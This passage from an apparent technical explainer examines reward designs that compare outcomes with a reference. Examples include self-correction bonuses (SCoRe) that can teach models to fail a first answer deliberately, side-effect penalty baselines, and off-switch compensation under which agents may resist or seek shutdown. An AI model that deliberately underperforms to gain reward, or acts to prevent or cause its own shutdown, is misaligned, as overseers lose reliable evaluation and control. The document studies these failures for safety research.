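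The designer can keep a large bonus by also comparing the first answer with a fixed score of 0. This adds a × r₁ and brings the total to r₁ + (1 + a)r₂. With a = 10, two right answers now score 12 and a correction scores 11. The repair also works for a longer series of attempts because the comparisons cancel, as they do with a potential. Each attempt between the first and the last raises one comparison and lowers the next by the same amount, so without the repair only the first would be worth spoiling. But if the designer rewards improvement without penalizing deterioration, the model can spoil every other attempt and collect the bonus each time it recovers.

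### How SCoRe taught a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used a bonus with a weight of 10, far above the threshold. In their method, SCoRe, a model attempts a problem, reads an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and answers again without being told whether the first answer was right. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash was less accurate on the second attempt because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

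The researchers first tried plain reinforcement learning with a reward for the second answer only. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, since the model soon learned to repeat its first answer. On the training problems, repeating can earn as much reward as correcting mistakes, because a model that has learned the best possible first answer gets the full reward for giving it again. Only the ability to correct carries over to new problems, and the reward didn't favour it. Supervised training on examples of corrections also did little, with a gain of at most 1.8 points from the first answer to the second.

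SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for changing how it writes the first, so the model has to earn its reward by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds the bonus of 10(r₂ − r₁) to the second one's reward. The penalty on changes to the first answer has a weight of 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming in stage one, and 0.01 in stage two.

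The results below are percentages of all problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash did the mathematics problems (MATH), and an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, did the programming problems (HumanEval).

| Test | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
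| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

On MATH, the change in accuracy from the first answer to the second went from −11.2 points to +4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. On HumanEval, however, the model learned to correct many more mistakes. Its first answers there got slightly worse, by only two problems out of 164.

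The bonus improved accuracy less than its size suggests. Without it, the model got 60.0 percent of first answers and 62.6 percent of second answers right on MATH. Adding the bonus left first-answer accuracy unchanged and raised second-answer accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500, which could be chance. Skipping the first stage lowered second-answer accuracy by 3 points.

### Why the large bonus did not reward failure

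Kumar and colleagues credited each of the SCoRe model's answers only with its own immediate reward, so the model had no incentive to fail first, even though a wrong answer followed by a correct one has the highest total in the table. The training algorithm used only r₁ to adjust the first answer, so a wrong first answer earned 0 however well the model corrected it. The second answer earned r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁) = 11r₂ − 10r₁, but by then the model could no longer change r₁.

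With credit assigned this way, the bonus makes the second answer count eleven times as much, and r₁ serves as a baseline. After a wrong first answer, a right second answer earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. After a right first answer, a right second answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −10. The difference is 11 in both cases, so on average the bonus doesn't favour correcting a mistake over keeping a right answer.

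If the designer instead credited the first answer with all later rewards, discounted by 0.9, its total would be r₁ + 0.9(11r₂ − 10r₁) = −8r₁ + 9.9r₂, so failing first would increase the total for a given r₂. The researchers tried crediting later rewards to the first answer, with a discount factor of 0.8 and a bonus weight of 1, and the model went back to repeating itself. But at that discount factor, failing first increases the total only if the bonus weight is above 1.25, so this experiment couldn't show whether a model would learn to fail on purpose.

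The penalty for changing the first answer is much weaker protection. It grows with the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write its answers than the base model was. On a problem that the base model solves half of the time, a model that always fails must double the probability of its wrong answers. This incurs a penalty of 0.69 times the penalty's weight, or 0.07 points in stage one and 0.007 in stage two. If the first answer were credited with the undiscounted total, failing and then correcting would earn 11 points, 9 more than being right both times, and the penalty could not outweigh that difference. The penalty probably helps instead by starting the second stage with a model that makes serious first attempts and already revises them. Such a model can earn the bonus from real mistakes and is less likely to learn to make mistakes deliberately.

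A drawback of crediting each answer separately is that the first answer gets no credit for making the second easier, for instance by showing its working so that errors are easy to find.

### Models that did lower their first score

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports this exploit in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained to correct their own programs. Both answers in an exchange shared a single reward. When that reward was just r₂ − r₁, the models often learned to lower r₁ deliberately. This is to be expected from the formula, because an exchange that starts with a right answer can earn at most 0, while one that starts with a wrong answer earns at least 0.

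SCoRe's penalty on the first answer did not help the small models. They rarely revised their answers, so constraining the first answer also constrained the second, and training collapsed. When Qwen2.5-1.5B's second answer was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for Gemini. Training with the penalty did not collapse for a version of Qwen that the researchers had first taught to revise its answers.

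They settled on a reward of r₂ − 0.5r₁, which halves the penalty for a right first answer. In principle, this still favours failing first, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1, while two right answers earn 0.5. A bonus weight of 3 in the formula above gives the same trade-off. Yet the models' first answers improved. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, Qwen got 45.0 percent right at the first attempt and 54.2 percent at the second, up from 9.0 and 10.2 percent, although part of that rise only restored performance lost in an earlier round of training.

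The likely reason is that a right first answer is easy to repeat. After training, Qwen's second answer was right 96 percent of the time when the first was right, and 20 percent of the time when the first was wrong. The average reward was therefore about 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46 after a right first answer and 0.20 after a wrong one, ignoring the partial credit that the actual reward gave for each test a program passed. Ordinary mistakes lowered the reward because the model could seldom correct them. But a model that can already produce the right answer can get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer first and the right one second. The incentive to fail first grows as the model gets better at correcting itself, so a reward that was harmless early in training may not remain harmless.

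With a general bonus weight a, let c be the chance of a right second answer after a right first one, and d the chance after a wrong one. Being right first pays if

c − d > (a − 1)/(a + 1)

For a = 10, the difference must exceed 0.82. For SCoRe's model it was 0.83 on MATH but only 0.62 on HumanEval, so SCoRe's credit assignment was probably essential on HumanEval. These figures compare different problems, and the easy ones make c look higher and d look lower than they would be for a single problem.

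#### A reward that pays for the first answer in full

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, also saw this exploit in their own codebase. Their method trains a model to stand by correct answers when someone argues against them. The model answers a question, writes the strongest case it can against its answer, judges whether that case reaches the right answer, and then gives a final answer. Because the method rewards correcting a flawed first answer, the model can gain reward by giving one. They don't say which version of the reward produced the exploit or how far accuracy fell.

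The reward in their main experiments is 1 point for a correct first answer, 0.4 for a correct ruling and 1 for a correct final answer. A correct final answer earns 2 points instead if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong, because the model then has to find the solution itself. The table covers cases where the ruling and the final answer are correct.

| First answer | Opposing answer | Reward | Reward if the first answer earned nothing |
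|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Fully rewarding a correct first answer exactly offsets the extra point for recovering from two wrong answers. In training, the opposing answer was right after 38 percent of wrong first answers, so even a model that always recovered would lose 0.38 points on average by getting the first answer wrong. Without the first-answer reward, the same model would gain 0.62 points on average by getting it wrong.

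To check for the exploit, Abbasloo and Cheng compared first-answer accuracy between training runs at the same number of steps and found no drop in the runs that included an opposing argument. They describe this as a control rather than a result because training raised first-answer accuracy in every run. First answers could also have improved more under another reward, so the best comparison is with a model trained on first answers alone. The researchers provide that comparison, and they also trained both base models with SCoRe, including its bonus weight of 10. The table gives average first-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks, in percent.

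| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 27.0 |
| First answers only | 54.1 | 37.0 |
| Opposing argument, main reward | 55.6 | 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 55.3 | 32.9 |

Neither model shows signs of the exploit under the main reward. SCoRe's first answers on Gemma scored 4 points below those of the model trained on first answers alone, but there are more ordinary explanations than the exploit. SCoRe rewarded the first answer in only the last 50 of Gemma's 100 training steps, and about 5 percent of its first answers during training had an unreadable format. The scores also varied widely between runs.

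In another of their experiments, the model could earn more by answering wrongly at first. The experiment halved the reward for the first answer and added 0.3 for a correction the model made by itself. Recovering from two wrong answers could then earn 2.7, while being right throughout could earn only 1.9. After 150 steps, first-answer accuracy was 70.6 percent, compared with 71.0 percent under the main reward, a difference of one question out of 327. The model may not have discovered that it could earn more this way. Even after training with the main reward, Qwen recovered from two wrong answers only about 4 percent of the time.

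#### Falls in accuracy with other causes

First answers can also get worse when the model has no incentive to spoil them. For comparison, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen only on second answers, using first answers they had generated beforehand, so the model could not gain by spoiling its own. Its first-answer accuracy on ODEX, a set of programming problems it had not trained on, still fell from 21.2 to 10.9 percent. The same network writes both answers, so training on one can damage the other.

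This model would also rank first if self-correction were measured by the gain in accuracy from the first answer to the second. It gained 13.7 points (from 10.9 to 24.6 percent), while the model trained on r₂ − 0.5r₁ gained only 5.9 (from 23.0 to 28.9 percent). But the latter was more accurate on both answers. A developer who chooses between models by the size of the gain can therefore favour bad first answers even if no model was ever rewarded for improvement.

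### Learning from mistakes without paying for them

Another option is to separate the mistake from the reward for fixing it. *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model on mathematics problems with GRPO and collects its wrong answers to problems that it solves between a third and two thirds of the time. Every five training iterations, the model gets some of these problems back with its wrong solutions and writes an analysis of what went wrong, followed by a new solution. If the new solution is right, the training algorithm reinforces only the analysis.

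The original mistake earned a reward of 0, and a later correction does not change that. The model could still influence which problems it sees again, but the words that contained the error get no reward for the correction. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 58.8 to 64.8 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for GRPO alone. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 74.6 to 77.8 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for GRPO alone. The experiments didn't test whether models fail on purpose, so the case that the method protects against this rests on its design.

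### Forgetting in order to relearn

Some curiosity rewards compare an agent's skill or knowledge with what it was before. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors may get stuck watching something random, which it will never learn to predict. Gershman describes a 2007 design by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues that instead sends the agent where it expects its errors to shrink. The decrease in error is called *learning progress*. Related methods reward *competence progress*, an improvement in how well the agent performs a task. In both cases the reference point is the agent's earlier ability, so one might worry that the agent would forget things in order to learn them again.

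If the reward is the drop in error, and increases are penalized at the same rate, an agent can't gain by forgetting a task and relearning it. Suppose an agent has reduced its error on a task to 0.2. Forgetting raises the error to 1, for a reward of −0.8. Relearning on the next step gives a reward of 0.8, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 0.72, so the agent loses 0.08. If the designer ignores increases, the agent gains 0.72. If the designer rewards the size of the change in either direction, it gains 1.52. A designer might have good reason to reward changes in either direction, because this sends the agent back to tasks it has started to forget.

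A gap in the measurements can have the same effect. Suppose the system measures errors only during practice and rewards the agent for the drop in error between the start and end of each session. The agent leaves a task at an error of 0.2, forgets some of it while practising other things, and returns at 0.6. Relearning the task earns a reward of 0.4, but the earlier increase is not penalised because it happened between sessions. The agent can repeat this indefinitely by rotating between tasks that interfere with each other. The designer can prevent this by carrying the last recorded error over to the next session. Another option is to reward the agent only when the error falls below its previous minimum. This limits the total reward for each task, but the agent then gets nothing for recovering a lost skill.

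It also helps if the part of the system that earns the reward for progress isn't the part that learns. Gershman describes an agent from 2007 with several "experts", each learning its own way of acting, and a selector that decides which expert is in control. During an early exploratory phase, the selector's reward is the prediction error of the expert it chose. The selector could make an expert forget only by choosing to train a different one, and only if that training damaged the first.

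According to studies that Gershman cites, people also prefer tasks on which they are improving. In one experiment, children aged 4 and 5 could take a pencil within easy reach or jump for a higher one. When asked to fetch a pencil, most took the easy one, but when asked to play a game of getting the pencil, they tended to jump. The children made the task harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but they didn't make themselves worse at it.

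It is unclear whether any artificial agent has learned to forget so that it can relearn. Gershman reports no such case, but the paper is theoretical and includes no experiment that could have produced one.

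## Comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise

An agent's past rewards, predictions and earlier attempts all depend on its own behaviour, so it can influence any reference point based on them. A designer can instead use a counterfactual, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent can't change that, so it can't have what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental goal to influence it. However, nobody can observe a counterfactual, so the designer needs a model of it.

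Suppose the alarm agent's reward on each step is its level reward minus the level reward it would have received if it had never pressed the switch. The subtracted rewards add up to 0 if the room was quiet at the start and to −10 if the alarm was sounding. The agent's policy doesn't affect these totals, so policies rank the same as they do under the level reward alone, and the agent never gains by starting an alarm.

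The designer could also restart the comparison on every step, so that it measures only what the last action changed. This lets the agent move the reference. Suppose the room has a timer that sets off the alarm one step later. Setting the timer has no effect on the next step, so the agent gets 0. On the following step, the agent cancels the alarm just before it sounds and gets 0 − (−1) = +1, because the alarm would have sounded if the agent had done nothing. This loop earns 0.9 after discounting, and the agent can repeat it forever. The designer can prevent this by including all later consequences of inaction in the comparison. Setting the timer then gives the agent −9 and cancelling it gives +10, which the discount reduces to +9, so the loop earns nothing.

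### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have mostly used such references to discourage side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. The designer cannot list everything the agent should leave alone, so the reward includes a general penalty for changing the world:

reward = task reward − β × (distance between the present state and a baseline state)

The weight β sets how much the penalty matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

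- The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent started.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

One of their test environments has a vase on a conveyor belt that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The remaining details are invented to make the incentives easy to calculate. An untouched vase breaks on step 5, and a vase that the agent takes off and puts back breaks on step 6. With the first two baselines, the agent loses 1 point for each step when the vase is broken in one world and intact in the other. With the stepwise baseline, it loses 1 point for each action that changes whether the vase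 will eventually break.

| Baseline | Leaves the vase alone | Takes it off the belt | Takes it off and puts it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −16 | 50 | 35 |
| Inaction | 0 | 34 | 49 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 49 | 48 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent does what the designer wants, but it would take the vase off the belt even without the 50 points, to avoid the penalty of 16. This is called *interference*, which means preventing a change that is not the agent's business. It does no harm here, but if the belt carried a customer's sushi, the agent would take it away.

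The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the vase also breaks in the imagined world without the agent. But once the agent has rescued the vase, it loses a point on every step because the vase would otherwise have broken. It scores higher if it collects the 50 points and then puts the vase back to be broken. Undoing one's own work to shrink the penalty is called *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, so putting the vase back adds a second penalty.

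### What the gridworld agents did

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents with each baseline and several measures of distance. Their main measure, *relative reachability*, is the average amount by which the agent's actions have made other states harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. Besides the vase example, they tested agents in an environment where a belt carries sushi to a customer, and in a room where the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which the agent cannot retrieve it. The table gives the results for a version of relative reachability that also counts delays in reaching a state.

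| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Keeps the vase safe | Takes the safe route |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back on the belt | Takes the safe route |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Takes the safe route |

The results also depended on the measure of distance. A simpler measure, based only on how hard it was to get back to the baseline state, failed in the box room with every baseline. Both routes moved the box irreversibly, so both received the maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter one. When relative reachability counted only permanent losses, the inaction baseline no longer led to offsetting. The agent could always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt incurred no penalty to offset.

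These results show the incentives clearly, but the conditions were favourable. For each environment, the researchers chose the β that gave the best behaviour by a standard hidden from the agent, and they calculated the baselines with a perfect model of the environment.

In another test, agents could disable an off-switch. With the inaction baseline, they disabled it when the penalty counted only lost options, but not when it also counted gained options. This makes sense because an agent that does nothing gets switched off, so disabling the switch leaves it with more options than the baseline, and only the second penalty counts that gain.

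The stepwise baseline needs lookahead to handle this case. In an example from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), the agent has two steps to disable the switch. If the penalty is calculated as if an agent that does nothing now can still act on the next step, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1 point. If the comparison is with an actual shutdown, the penalty is 10 points with a discount factor of 0.9.

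### When undoing is the right thing to do

Two years later, some of the same researchers recommended going back to the inaction baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline with look-ahead penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so leaving the door open incurs no further penalty. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world where the agent never opened the door and the vase stays intact, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

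Krakovna and colleagues' new method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but only up to what would have been possible if it had done nothing. Suppose the agent could complete a future task in 2 steps, worth 0.9² = 0.81, but would have needed 5 steps after doing nothing, worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. It receives credit for only 0.59. Saving the sushi earns no credit, because the customer would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing. By their definition, an incentive to interfere exists when some policy earns more than doing nothing, without any task reward. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in environments without randomness.

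In the experiments, agents took the sushi once per episode without the baseline and never with it. When a small neural network estimated the values, they took it 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. Agents using the network were less reliable at avoiding side effects. In a puzzle with three boxes, they caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without any penalty.

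Offsetting is therefore sometimes wanted. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, propose a way to tell when it is. The agent should close the door again because opening it was only a means to the task, but it should leave the vase intact because saving the vase was the purpose of taking it off the belt. Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction. If the designer had a causal diagram of the environment, the penalty could exempt the effects of completing the task, but this requires a task with a definite goal and knowledge of its consequences.

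Krakovna and colleagues had suggested the simpler fix of rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. In the invented example, a reward of more than 1 point per step for a safe vase would stop the agent from putting it back. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward might also outweigh the penalty for real damage, and that some tasks have no finished state. The agent would also have a new reason to avoid being switched off, since it would lose the continuing reward.

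Lindner and colleagues also question whether inaction is a safe baseline. An agent driving on a motorway would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had noted in 2018 that a driving agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. In a chaotic environment where small movements eventually change the weather, almost everything the agent does takes the world far from the baseline. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting, and a weak one may fail to prevent serious damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, rather than comparing one specific course of events with another.

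### Side effects since 2021

Later work has extended these penalties but has not settled on a baseline. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a penalty for changing what the agent could achieve under other goals also produced cautious behaviour in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, so that the agent is not penalised repeatedly for one action, and counts only changes for the worse. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, compare each action a language-model agent proposes with a cautious default, such as doing nothing, and adjust the penalty's weight according to how often harm occurs.

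Inaction can also serve as a standard for performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) relates its baseline to earlier work that measured whether optimisation had left things worse than no optimisation would have. A side-effect penalty uses inaction differently, and if it counts every change, it discourages large improvements as well as harm.

For office work, the user's permission may be a better reference than inaction. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task listed the changes the user had authorised, and any other change counted as damage. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting might cancel the whole series. A comparison with inaction would count the requested cancellation as a change too, even though the user authorised it. Agents made unauthorised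 changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 percent.

An agent's actions cannot change such a list, and checking it doesn't require a model of what would have happened otherwise. But someone has to write the list for every task, which is the work that side-effect penalties were meant to avoid. The benchmark also measures whether agents had permission, not how much harm they did.

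### Compensation for an interruption

A counterfactual can also set the size of a payment. Suppose an agent expects a return of 10 if it continues its work and 3 if someone stops it. It then has a reason to prevent the interruption. The designer can remove this reason by paying the difference:

payment = value of continuing − value of stopping = 10 − 3 = 7

With a payment of 7, the agent is indifferent. With 6, it still gains by avoiding the interruption, and with 8, it gains by causing one. Stuart Armstrong made the first proposal of this kind in 2010, according to Arbital's *Utility indifference*. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove that too low a payment can make an agent give up some utility to keep its off-switch from being pressed, and that too high a payment can make it give up some utility to get the switch pressed. They warn that an agent whose payment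 is too high might do harm on purpose so that people switch it off, which would be relief-seeking on a large scale.

If the agent must give up reward to influence the switch, the payment can be slightly wrong without giving it a reason to do so. Suppose there is an even chance of an interruption, and the agent can give up 0.25 points to make it certain or impossible. Any payment between 6.5 and 7.5 then leaves the agent with no reason to do either. The range narrows as the number of points given up falls, so a more capable agent, which can influence the switch for fewer points, needs a more accurate payment.

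The right payment also changes as the agent works. If the agent gets lucky and now expects 20 from continuing, a payment of 7 is 10 points short. The designer therefore has to keep recalculating the payment until the interruption, and nobody can check the result because the interrupted work never continues.

An agent that plans by its own estimates needs a compensating reward that matches them, even if they are wrong. Suppose stopping brings 3 and continuing brings 10, but the agent expects continuing to bring 12. A compensating reward of 7 raises the value of stopping to only 10, so the agent resists. A reward of 9 makes it indifferent, but if it later learns from experience that continuing brings only 10, it will start to seek interruptions, because stopping still brings 12.

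*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that the timing of the comparison also matters. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 from a route that avoids the off-switch, but only 9 once it has arrived at the switch. If the compensating reward only matches what the agent expects on arrival, being stopped is worth 9, so the agent still takes the route that avoids the switch.

#### Some agents need no payment

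When an interruption temporarily overrides an agent's actions without changing its reward, the training algorithm determines whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions. Suppose the agent's best next action is worth 10, but an operator forces it to take one worth 4. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values the previous state by the best available next action, so it uses 10 and the interruption doesn't affect the estimate. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action the agent actually took. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this makes its estimate 0.1 × 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 0.54 lower than it would have been without the interruption. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show that adding this amount back corrects the estimate. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO also learn from what actually happened, so they would presumably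 need a correction too.

Arbital notes that the original analysis of these algorithms assumed an agent that cannot modify itself. According to Everitt and colleagues, the analysis defined a safely interruptible agent as one whose behavior would be optimal in a world without interruptions, but did not explain what this means for the agent's incentives.

### How an agent can move the compensation

Even with a perfect model, the compensation can be wrong if it is based on a slightly different quantity from the one the designer intended. Soares and colleagues calculate it from the average return in cases where the off-switch is not pressed. In their example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its off-switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch then stays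 unpressed only after heads, so the average return without a press rises to 10. The agent gets 10 points for heads, and for tails it gets compensation that brings its total to 10.

The agent has changed the reference by choosing when the interruption comes. After tails, it would have earned nothing even if it had left the switch alone, so the correct compensation would bring its total to 0. With that compensation, the arm is worth only 5, the same as watching. Soares and colleagues suggest that this kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem. Arbital describes a later attempt by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. According to Arbital, their agent might misjudge the real world because it ignores true links between the switch and other events.

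Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the problem in some tasks by fixing the counterfactual in advance. In their example, a robot hands out wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone with a wristband. It loses 1 point if one of the rare human checks finds a mistake. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough earns about 0.50 points per person, and giving them to everyone earns 0.99. The designers remove the incentive to give wristbands to everyone by basing the reward for drinks on whether the person *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot can't influence this, because it depends only on the person's age.

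Always checking IDs would be a poor policy, because the robot loses a point each time it asks. The counterfactual policy doesn't have to be good if we only use it to settle a question of fact, whereas a side-effect baseline has to be safe because the penalty keeps the agent close to it. But this method can't replace compensation for an off-switch, because if the reward depended on whether people would have pressed the switch in an imagined world, their decision in the real one would have no effect.

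#### Damage that the payment makes good

A more serious flaw is that the payment rises when the agent makes shutdown worse. Suppose the agent from the first example is building machines and can save 1 point by leaving out the part that halts them when someone shuts down the agent. If it does, continuing is worth 11, but a shutdown is worth −100 because the machines would keep running.

| | Continuing | Stopping, before payment | Payment | Stopping, after payment |
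|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that halt | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Machines that don't halt | 11 | −100 | 111 | 11 |

The agent leaves the part out to gain 1 point, and it would do so however bad the shutdown became. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds for any such reward, and they consider it harder to fix than the problem with the coin. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which indifference does work. An indifferent agent must happen to keep people watchful and able to stop both it and any machines it has built, and acting cautiously must not reduce its reward. Even then, the paper guarantees only a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions.

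The payment may not last if the agent can change its own reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would lose nothing by deleting the payment, since with it the agent's total is the same whether it is stopped or continues. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of stopping. Subtracting 99 percent of it would give a payment of 10 − 0.99 × 3 = 7.03, so being stopped would be worth 0.03 more than continuing. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, which can create a similar small bonus. The paper argues that the agent would lose more by walking to the button than it would gain from the bonus, if the button is far enough away.

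### Replies to the indifference problem

The problem was still open in 2026. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. They show that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent an off-switch from being pressed, or cause it to be pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Patience, which makes an agent more useful, can strengthen this incentive.

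*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's own proposal, an agent with incomplete preferences. An agent that is exactly indifferent between continuing and stopping starts to prefer either option if that option improves by 0.01. An agent with incomplete preferences still has no preference between a longer and a shorter run after a small improvement to one of them. If training could produce such an agent, nobody would have to calculate an exact payment.

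*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead changes the agent's goal. According to the paper, the method works with any goal, gives the agent no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown, and does not require a model of the environment. An extension covers new agents that the original agent builds.

Others question whether an agent should be indifferent at all. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that agents never cause a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe ought to encourage one. According to *The Law of Stop*, Vincent Conitzer goes further and proposes an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. Such an agent would not resist a shutdown, but the designer would have to make sure it couldn't get one sooner by causing trouble.

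### The price of a counterfactual

A reference from the agent's own history is easy to obtain. A running average requires storing only one number, and the designer has already measured the score of an earlier attempt. But the designer has to make sure that the agent loses at least as much by lowering the reference as it gains later. A counterfactual reference avoids this requirement but needs a model, and how accurate the model must be depends on how it is used.

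If the designer subtracts the imagined reward on every step, as in the alarm room, a mistake in the model shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does no harm. Mistakes matter more with a side-effect penalty. If the model wrongly predicts that the vase would have survived without the agent, the agent loses reward unless it rescues the vase, so it again has an incentive to interfere. Compensation is the most sensitive to mistakes because the agent receives it only after an interruption. Any error gives the agent an incentive of the same size to cause or avoid interruptions.

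Learning the model from experience makes this comparison easier but can give the agent some control over the reference again. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimated the inaction baseline from what had happened when the agent did nothing, and got results similar to those with an exact model. Where the agent had not yet tried doing nothing, they assumed the world would stay as it was. In principle, an agent that never waited beside the conveyor belt would keep a baseline in which the belt stood still, so it would have a reason to take the sushi.

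## Testing whether a trained agent seeks contrast or relief

A designer who has checked the reward still has to test the agent. Calculations with the reward show which behaviour would earn the most, but training may not find that behaviour, and the agent may apply something else it learned in training to a new situation. An agent can therefore have a reason to take the sushi and still never take it.

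### What reward does to an agent

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against treating reward as what a trained agent wants. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which use reward to strengthen whatever led to an action. In one example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the button strengthens a tendency to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but in Turner's view it still has no motive to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to pursue button presses. It might even avoid the button, since rewarding itself for pressing it would weaken its interest in rubbish.

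One objection is that training selects agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal of a maze is the only red object in it, training can equally well produce an agent that heads for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for the number of their descendants without making that number their aim.

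An agent can learn to seek relief without caring about reward. If the alarm agent happens to press the switch twice and receives a bonus for the second press, training strengthens the double press, and the alarms can continue through habit alone. Turner's argument is also weaker for language models, as Turner later acknowledged. These models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about earning it can occur early enough for training to strengthen them.

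What the agent has learned matters once its situation changes. Suppose an agent earns a bonus for switching off alarms, other people set off every alarm in training, and the agent never happens to press the switch in a quiet room. At least three lessons fit this training equally well:

| What the agent learned | Someone else's alarm | Quiet room | Quiet room, once the agent knows the bonus has ended |
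|---|---|---|---|
| To keep the room quiet | Ends it | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| To press whenever it is at the switch | Ends it | Starts and ends alarms | Starts and ends alarms |
| To earn reward | Ends it | Starts and ends alarms | Does nothing |

Only the first situation occurs in training, so the agent's training score cannot distinguish the three.

### What training makes more common

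Redwood Research predicts an agent's motivations from how strongly the behaviour each motivation produces causes training to select that motivation, and from how likely the motivation was beforehand. A preliminary experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, shows that this prior likelihood can matter. Training a model on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could make the model hack more or less often, depending on the documents. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about people who enjoy relief, which may affect what the models do before any designer rewards them for ending a problem.

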